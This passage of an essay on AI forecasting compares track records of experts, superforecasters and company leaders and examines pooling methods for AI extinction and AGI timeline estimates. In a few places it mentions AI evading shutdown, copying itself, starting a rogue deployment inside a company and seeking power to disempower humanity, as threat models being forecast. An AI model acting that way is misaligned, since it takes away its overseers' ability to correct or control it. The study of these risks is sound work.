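One of the panel's most quoted results was wrong as first published. The organisers reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. They had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when surveyed at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, following up an objection that another reader had raised, explained why a share of votes can't stand in for a probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel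 to recognise it if it happens and 20% to choose "rapid" mistakenly if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

A panellist who answered 23% and had the same view of their colleagues would believe in rapid progress with a probability of only about 4%. The institute corrected the wording. It had asked about votes because anyone can count them in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. But at least one superforecaster on the panel had misread the question and given a personal probability, and others may well have done the same. The 23% therefore mixes panellists' own beliefs with their predictions of other people's beliefs, which methods such as pivoting need as separate inputs.

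Few of LEAP's forecasts have resolved, and the early ones are mostly too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. So the result is less dramatic than it looks, but it still came about five years before the median expert's date.

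The same happened with METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI completes at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

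Superforecasters did not always predict the slowest progress. LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that AI had matched that baseline but not beaten it by July 2026, so the superforecasters' date looks the closest.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, warned against reading much into that early date. It pointed out that many of the people who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. It also objected that the human baseline was old, that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that one system might pass by luck because several enter every two weeks. It stressed that superforecasters were still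 almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions from prediction platforms, but that lead had disappeared by July.

### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

The broadest review of recent AI forecasts is by Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist who writes about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

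The table combines figures from Todd's review with the LEAP medians above.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3–3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
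| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

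Todd traced the errors to two habits. First, Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one, because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and it was unclear whether that would last. Second, Todd thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, and doubling the odds again from a score of 10% gives about 18%, while adding two points gives only 12%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both habits, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

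Todd's review covers a narrow set of questions. A participant chose which ones to write about afterwards, and many measure overlapping abilities, so a single acceleration in AI could have determined the outcome of most of them. Forecasters were often right when they expected little change. For example, Todd and most others correctly predicted that there would be no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The assessment of company leaders is even less precise, because most of them made public remarks instead of giving probabilities for a fixed list of questions.

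A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September and counted one as a success. The failures include statements by the heads of three AI companies that, by 2025, AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, or be smarter than any human. Five predictions are far too few to estimate a success rate. But the two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because the website counts any prediction that misses its deadline as wrong, while Todd asks how late it was. A leader whose forecasts all came true a year late would score zero on the website, but those forecasts would still be useful for anticipating what is coming.

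### Forecasters who were nearly right

Some people anticipated the pace of AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed forecasts from 421 people whom the AI Digest newsletter recruited around the start of that year. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and half expected such AI by 2030.

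Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, where it was 80.9%. They were too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). Their worst forecast was for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and was $30.4 billion.

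The survey doesn't show that worried people forecast AI better, since nearly everyone in it was worried and there was no calm group to compare them with. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were, if anything, slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Respondents also forecast only a year ahead, whereas the 2022 tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead.

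The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of AI progress is *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario put a year away takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

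### What averaging can't repair

Averaging helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low. This is partly why the 421 forecasters, as a group, predicted the FrontierMath result well. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. The pooled forecast almost exactly matched the result.

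On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' median and Todd's higher forecast were both far below the result, so no weighted average of the two could have reached it. If everyone on a panel shares an error of 20 percentage points and also has a separate random error of about 20 points, one member is typically off by 28 points and the average of 100 members is still off by 20. Adding one forecaster who errs in the other direction, as *AI 2027* did, would improve that average more than adding many members with the same bias.

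The tournament's AI forecasts have the same problem. The arithmetic mean of the experts' 24.6% and the superforecasters' 9.7% is about 17%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 16%. Both averages are less accurate than the experts' forecast alone.

Extremizing makes these forecasts even less accurate, because it lowers the probabilities given to events that happened. Squaring the odds, a common choice, turns the experts' 24.6% into about 10% and the superforecasters' 9.7% into about 1%. The experts' Brier score would rise from 0.57 to 0.82, and the superforecasters' logarithmic score would worsen from 2.3 to 4.5.

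The reference point is again part of the problem, because squaring the odds moves a forecast away from 50%. If the participants had started at 5% and moved up on evidence of progress, doubling the distance from 5% in log odds would have raised the experts' figure to 67% and the superforecasters' to 18%. If they had started at 30%, the same step would have lowered the experts' figure to 20%. Nobody recorded their starting estimates, so nobody could have known in 2022 whether to adjust the forecasts up or down.

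The four outcomes can't justify correcting the bias directly by adding a large fixed amount to everyone's log-odds. Raising the superforecasters' 9.7% to 50%, for example, would multiply their odds by about nine. All four outcomes were successes for AI, and to know whether events that superforecasters put at 10% happen more than 10% of the time, one also needs the events that didn't happen. A correction can also go out of date. Forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and a listener who had corrected for pessimism would have overshot by more.

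### Should a good record on AI progress count when the question is catastrophe?

Suppose experts put the risk of some AI catastrophe at 10% and superforecasters put it at 1%. Someone who trusted both groups equally before the tournament wants to use the four AI outcomes to decide how much weight to give each group now.

For each outcome, the likelihood ratio between the two groups is the probability that experts gave it divided by the probability that superforecasters gave it. The ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, the listener could multiply these ratios to get a combined ratio of 65. But all four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so the listener has to allow for overlap among the questions, just as for overlap among people. The table does this using the overlap formula, where r is now the correlation between questions.

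| Treatment of the four outcomes | Combined ratio | Weight on experts | Arithmetic mean of risk | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 50% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Fully overlapping (r = 1) | 2.8 | 74% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly overlapping (r = 0.5) | 5.3 | 84% | 8.6% | 7.1% |
| Independent (r = 0) | 65 | 98% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

Even the most extreme weighting doesn't quite double the risk estimate under the arithmetic mean, because the experts' higher estimate already contributes most of that mean. Under the geometric mean of odds, weighting can triple the estimate. Both calculations assume that the group that was right about benchmarks is equally likely to be right about catastrophe.

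One reasonable argument for that assumption is that most people's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how capable they expect AI to become. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So someone who has repeatedly underestimated progress has probably also given a risk estimate that is too low by their own reasoning. Wrong forecasts about language models may also come from a mistaken view of the technology, such as the belief that these systems only imitate and will soon stop improving, which would distort estimates of danger too.

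The direct evidence points the other way, though it is weak. When the institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, every correlation was close to zero. With at most 169 people, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.15. Scores based on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which pulls any correlation towards zero, and most of those questions weren't about AI. The finding rules out a strong link between general short-run accuracy and risk estimates, but people who are good at AI questions in particular could still hold a distinctive view of the risk.

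Skill at forecasting AI benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, which found good calibration overall but systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas. Benchmarks and catastrophes differ from each other more than most subjects on those platforms do. A forecaster can predict next year's mathematics scores by extending the trend in past scores, but there is no trend to extend for whether AI that outperforms its makers will obey them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists how forecasting skill decays on unfamiliar kinds of question among the things researchers still have to find out. It is about AI forecasters, but nobody has measured this decay for human forecasters on this subject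 either.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that insiders with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. If so, an insider's good record on timelines may be only weak evidence about the part of the risk estimate on which they and a colleague disagree.

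Weighting forecasters by their track records can also lead to double counting, because they may have already corrected for their past errors. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP asked the same people twice how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Anyone who gives superforecasters' 2026 forecasts less weight because of their 2022 results is penalising them for an error they have at least partly corrected. The 2022 results are fairer evidence against estimates from that year.

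The track record bears directly on timelines, so people who have forecast AI progress well over several years deserve more weight on when AI will reach a given ability. The leaders' dates also deserve some attention, once moved later to allow for their optimism. For catastrophe, it seems better to split the question. A listener can take the speed of progress mainly from people with good records on it, and the risk at each speed from a wider group with roughly equal weights. Suppose the accurate forecasters give rapid progress a 60% chance and the others give it 20%, and the wider group puts the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. The overall risk is then 6.8% using the accurate forecasters' figure and 3.6% using the others'. The track record affects the estimate only through the speed of progress, which is what it tested. Even certainty that progress will be rapid could not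 raise the estimate above 10%, and people who think the risk is far higher or lower than that must disagree about something that no benchmark has measured.

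## What do the methods give when applied to AI extinction and timeline estimates?

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute provide the best data for applying the pooling rules to AI extinction, because in both, people with opposing views argued for weeks before giving final figures. One is the 2022 tournament, which asked about the end of the century as well as about benchmarks. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

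The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants who commented on the results blamed both the format and the subject. One wanted video calls instead of comment threads, and another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by then. Critics also suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. The institute ran a second project to test whether more contact would help.

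### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project ran in April and May 2023. A journal version of the paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work.

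The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated one-to-one calls.

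| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments achieved even less than this small movement suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the policy response to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic changed a figure only to correct a typo.

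### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Suppose a listener gives the two final medians equal weight. The table applies the rules from earlier sections to them and to the tournament's medians. "Doubled" means the listener takes the geometric mean of odds and doubles its log-odds distance from the stated reference point.

| Method | Tournament (0.38% and 3%) | Collaboration (0.12% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7% | 10.1% |
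| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Doubled from 50% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Doubled from 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Doubled from 0.1% | 10.5% | 23% |

For the collaboration, the highest result is more than 700 times the lowest, and each depends on a different assumption.

The arithmetic mean of 10.1% is about half of the concerned group's 20%. It suits a listener who thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right model of AI risk. The sceptics don't think so. A sceptic who puts the overall risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to the view that the risk is 20%, since 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. A listener who averages the two estimates overrules that judgment. This may be reasonable, since superforecasters underestimated AI progress so badly in 2022, but the result then depends mostly on the choice of weights. With a 10% weight on the concerned camp, the mean falls to 2.1%.

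The geometric mean of 1.7% is sensitive to the exact size of the sceptics' small number. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, it would fall to 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 10%. People may not be able to tell such small numbers apart. A reader of the tournament announcement pointed out that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested them. Even a much weaker effect would change the geometric mean substantially.

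Doubling from 50% gives 0.03%, which is below the median of either camp. This method multiplies the two camps' odds, 1/4 × 1/832, and makes sense only if everybody started at 50% and then saw independent evidence. On that assumption, even the concerned group's 20% reflects reassuring evidence, because it is below 50%, and hardly anyone in this debate would describe their reasoning that way.

With a starting probability of 1%, the concerned group's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 25 and the sceptics' a ratio of about 1/8. Multiplying them gives a net ratio of about 3, which raises 1% to 2.9%. With a starting probability of 0.1%, the concerned group's ratio is 250 and the sceptics' is close to 1, so the result is 23%, which is higher than either group's median. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which is the reference-point problem again. Multiplying the ratios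 also treats the two groups' evidence as independent, although they had spent two months discussing the same arguments.

A listener could instead take the median of all 22 people's final estimates. This is 2.2%, midway between the highest sceptic's 2% and the lowest concerned participant's 2.4%. But it depends on the organisers having recruited 11 people for each side. With one more sceptic and one fewer concerned participant, the median would have been 2% or less.

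### The question can matter more than the rule

The project also included questions about outcomes less extreme than existential catastrophe. Some covered a group of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
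| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Any of the bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

The arithmetic mean is six times the geometric mean in the top row, and the two are almost equal in the bottom row. Over a thousand years, the two groups disagree mainly about when the danger will come. The concerned group expects most of it before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over later centuries. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters a great deal for decisions that depend on extinction this century, but hardly at all for decisions that depend on whether AI will eventually go badly wrong.

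Comparing figures across projects is riskier because the events often differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction, with experts' estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. But Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", and the institute asked its experts about the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Averaging 25% and 2% gives 13.5%, which isn't an estimate of the probability of either event.

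### Aumann's agreement theorem

Extremizing away from a shared starting probability assumes that the people whose estimates are being combined had one. A theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) can help check this. It shows that if two people have the same prior, both update by Bayes' rule, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

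The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that the two people have in common knowledge. Person 1's information divides this set into cells, and because the answer q₁ is common knowledge, person 1 would give q₁ in every cell. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average of those answers, so it is also q₁. By the same argument for person 2, it is q₂. Because the two people share a prior, the event has only one probability over the set, so q₁ = q₂.

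Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely worlds, in which the event happens in worlds 1 and 4, and the true world is 1. Alice can tell only whether the true world is one of the first two or one of the last two, so she says 50%. Bob can tell only whether it is world 4, so he says 33%. Each can work out the other's figure. But the figures aren't common knowledge, because Bob can't rule out world 3, where Alice wouldn't know whether he would say 33% or 100%.

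If they announce their estimates in turn, they end up agreeing. Once Bob has said 33%, everyone knows they aren't in world 4. In world 3, Alice would now say 0%. She still says 50%, so Bob learns enough about her evidence to rule out world 3, and he moves to 50% too.

Two people can also give the same probability based on different amounts of evidence. Aumann returns to a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen one flip, a head, gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If neither knows how many flips the other saw, each may trust their own estimate more. Aumann's result implies that they will still end up agreeing if they keep exchanging revised estimates.

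Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that two such people, however much each knows, can very probably get within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For a gap of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400 bits, or about fifty typed characters. The sceptics and the concerned group exchanged far more than that and stayed 20 points apart.

Two people can agree and still be wrong, though. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* lists as an open question when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct. In Kong's example with two coin flips, both people say 50% from the start, so they already agree, even though their combined evidence would determine the answer.

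### Did the two camps start from different probabilities?

Since the camps still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. It was probably the common prior. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups started with different priors and got little new evidence from discussion. The final medians differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. If the camps had started at the same probability, the likelihood ratio of the concerned group's evidence would have to be about 200 times that of the sceptics' evidence, and that difference would have to remain after eight weeks of discussion.

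The participants' reasoning also shows where different priors might come from. Sceptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than them.

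This difference affected the arithmetic. Sceptics often listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. To use invented numbers, if there are five such steps, each 25% likely given the ones before, the risk is about 0.1%. Concerned participants often listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three of those, each 93% likely given the ones before, the risk is about 20%. Neither calculation contains a mistake or requires private evidence.

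If that is the whole explanation, extremizing has no basis here, because the camps have no common starting point to move away from. Aumann similarly wrote in 1976 that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense when they are implicitly exchanging information, but not when they have "innate" differences in priors.

The reply is that the theorem's other conditions failed too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives two reasons to doubt that the theorem applies to real disputes: the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. Estimates become common knowledge only if people trust each other, and these camps mostly didn't. One question was how participants would change their own estimates if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of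 the risk. This was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said they wouldn't change their estimates at all.

Aumann anticipated that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias or of ignoring unpleasant information. If so, the other person's estimate is weak evidence, and they can keep disagreeing even if they began with the same prior.

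The participants' reasoning was also imperfect. The researchers dropped 13 conditional forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent. The researchers also asked how the concerned group would react if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants answered in ten minutes, this was one of the most alarming developments on the list. When they spent about an hour on it, the median answer was that it would lower their estimate of existential risk.

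*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that earlier agreement theorems assumed perfect Bayesians who both know the prior completely. Its results require only that people's statements during a conversation are calibrated in a suitable sense, and these results include the older theorems as a special case. This condition is much more realistic, but nobody can check whether forecasts of extinction meet it.

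In the wider field, the camps have probably failed to exchange a lot of evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never come across, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, but the finding suggests that some disagreement in large surveys exists because one side has never heard certain arguments.

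That explanation fits the 22 participants much less well. In a survey at the end, each camp described the other's best arguments roughly as the other camp did. The camps also didn't expect the next few years to resolve much of their disagreement. The best question they found for bringing their estimates closer was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. For a typical pair, one at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average.

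Most of that would come from the concerned participant lowering their risk estimate if the answer was no. The median sceptic gave this development only a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which partly meets this condition, so some sceptics may have raised their estimates since.

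So lasting disagreement doesn't prove that priors differ, because distrust and bad reasoning could also produce it. Of the possible explanations, only unshared evidence would justify extremizing, and it is the least supported explanation for these two groups. A listener who combines the groups' estimates is mostly choosing between ways of thinking about the future. An arithmetic mean, with weights the listener is prepared to defend, at least makes that choice explicit.

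### How other forecasters treated the disagreement

In 2022, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong public track records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Dropping the extremes helps keep a single tiny answer from pulling the result far down.

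The group didn't extremize. Its members had spent several weekly meetings going through the same report on AI risk, so the tournament evidence on teams supports that decision. The group also checked for selection effects, because some members had been closely involved in effective altruism before they joined, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. The estimate among the five who had not been closely involved was 14%.

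Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, much lower than Samotsvety's 25%. A commenter on the institute's summary of the tournament listed reasons to prefer each estimate. The tournament had a larger sample and paid for good answers, and the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave the lowest risks. Samotsvety's members had probably thought about AI for longer and understood it better. The commenter also warned that the questions were hard to compare, since AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity.

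Eli Lifland, who published Samotsvety's figures, ranked the sources he would defer to. First came individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on AI risk, then Samotsvety's aggregate, then superforecasters' aggregates, then AI experts with good judgment who hadn't studied the question closely. He gave little weight to large surveys of AI researchers because their answers changed wildly with the wording. He admitted he was biased about his own group. He also ranked people higher for having spent time on the question, and they are the group most affected by selection bias.

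Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, split the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters reviewed his argument and put the chance at 1%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
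| Aligning it is much harder than building it | 40% | 58% |
| It seeks power in damaging ways | 65% | 25% |
| It disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' pooled probabilities for each step gives 0.2%, but their pooled overall estimate was 1%. One likely reason is that forecasters who found one step probable tended to find the others probable too, and pooling each step separately loses this pattern. For example, if half of a panel gives each of two steps 90% and the other half gives each 10%, multiplying the averages gives 25%, while averaging the products gives 41%. A listener who wants a probability for the whole argument should therefore pool people's overall estimates.

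The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the early steps and much lower probabilities to the later ones. Sharing evidence about when advanced AI will arrive would therefore have done little to bring their total risk estimates closer.

Carlsmith updated somewhat towards the panel, but not heavily. Carlsmith hadn't found the written reviews very persuasive, and was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers alone on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. Carlsmith had also allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower. This last reason is sound if the 5% already included a discount for other people's doubts, because averaging it with their estimates would then count those doubts twice.

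### Averaging dates

A timeline forecast gives the probability that an event will have happened by each date. Two common ways to average several forecasts are to average the probabilities for each date, or to average the quantiles, such as the dates by which each forecaster sees a 25%, 50% or 75% chance.

If one forecaster's median for human-level AI is 2028 and another's is 2050, averaging the medians gives 2039. The table uses invented forecasts to show what each forecaster might believe about the years around 2039.

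| Human-level AI by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |
| 2028 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2030 | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| 2035 | 95% | 12% | 53.5% |
| 2040 | 98% | 22% | 60% |
| 2050 | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 2070 | 100% | 85% | 92.5% |

The early forecaster gives human-level AI a 3% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040, and the late one gives it 10%. The average of their medians falls in that period, even though neither expects human-level AI then. Averaging their probabilities instead puts the median at about 2033. That year is also unlikely, but the full averaged distribution still shows that AI may come very soon or much later.

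The choice of method matters most for preparation. Averaging probabilities gives a 42.5% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030. Averaging all the quantiles gives only about 10%, because it pulls each early date in one forecast towards a late date in the other. A government that relied on the averaged quantiles would treat human-level AI by the end of 2030 as a remote possibility, even though one of its two advisers considers it 80% likely.

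Averaging quantiles suits panels whose members use the same model and differ only through random errors in placing the date. Those errors cancel, and the result stays as narrow as the individual forecasts, whereas averaging probabilities would make it needlessly wide. The choice between the two methods, like the choice between the geometric and arithmetic means, depends on whether people disagree because of noise or because they have rival models. Rival models seem the better description for AI timelines, since one forecaster may expect AI to speed up its own development and another may not.

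### Two forecasts that use different finishing lines

The early and late forecasters have real counterparts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the eighth survey wave of its LEAP panel, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Six months later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project were forecasting different things, so 2050 and 2027 should not be averaged to get 2038 or 2039.

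| | LEAP's AGI | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Other requirements | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | None about sale or price | None about sale or price |
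| Who decides | Majority of LEAP panellists | The forecasters' own definition | The forecasters' own definition |
| Forecast | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

An AI could replace every researcher at one company without being able to do the work of accountants or lawyers. It could also stay inside the company that built it, in which case it would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition. LEAP's date is also for when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is first built.

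Different definitions don't explain the whole gap. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would easily pass LEAP's test of ability. Someone who gives such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 must give at least a 50% chance to LEAP's level of ability by then, leaving aside LEAP's other conditions on price, sale and the panel's vote. LEAP's experts gave their AGI a much lower chance than that, even by 2039. So a listener can use the definitions to set a lower limit on one group's answer to the other's question, but not to work out the exact number.

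The forecasts also come from different months. LEAP's panellists answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and that assessment was the largest single reason for the 2027 dates. An average would mix forecasts made with and without that evidence. It would be better to ask both groups the same question in the same week.

The wording used to define advanced AI can matter this much even when the same people are forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance by 2060 to an AI that could pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it. By 2070, they gave only a 13% chance to cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world as profoundly, and a 3.75% chance to AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

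### "If it happens" and "never"

LEAP's 2050 is also a conditional date. It is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To get the chance of AGI by a given date, a listener has to multiply by 80%:

| Date | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

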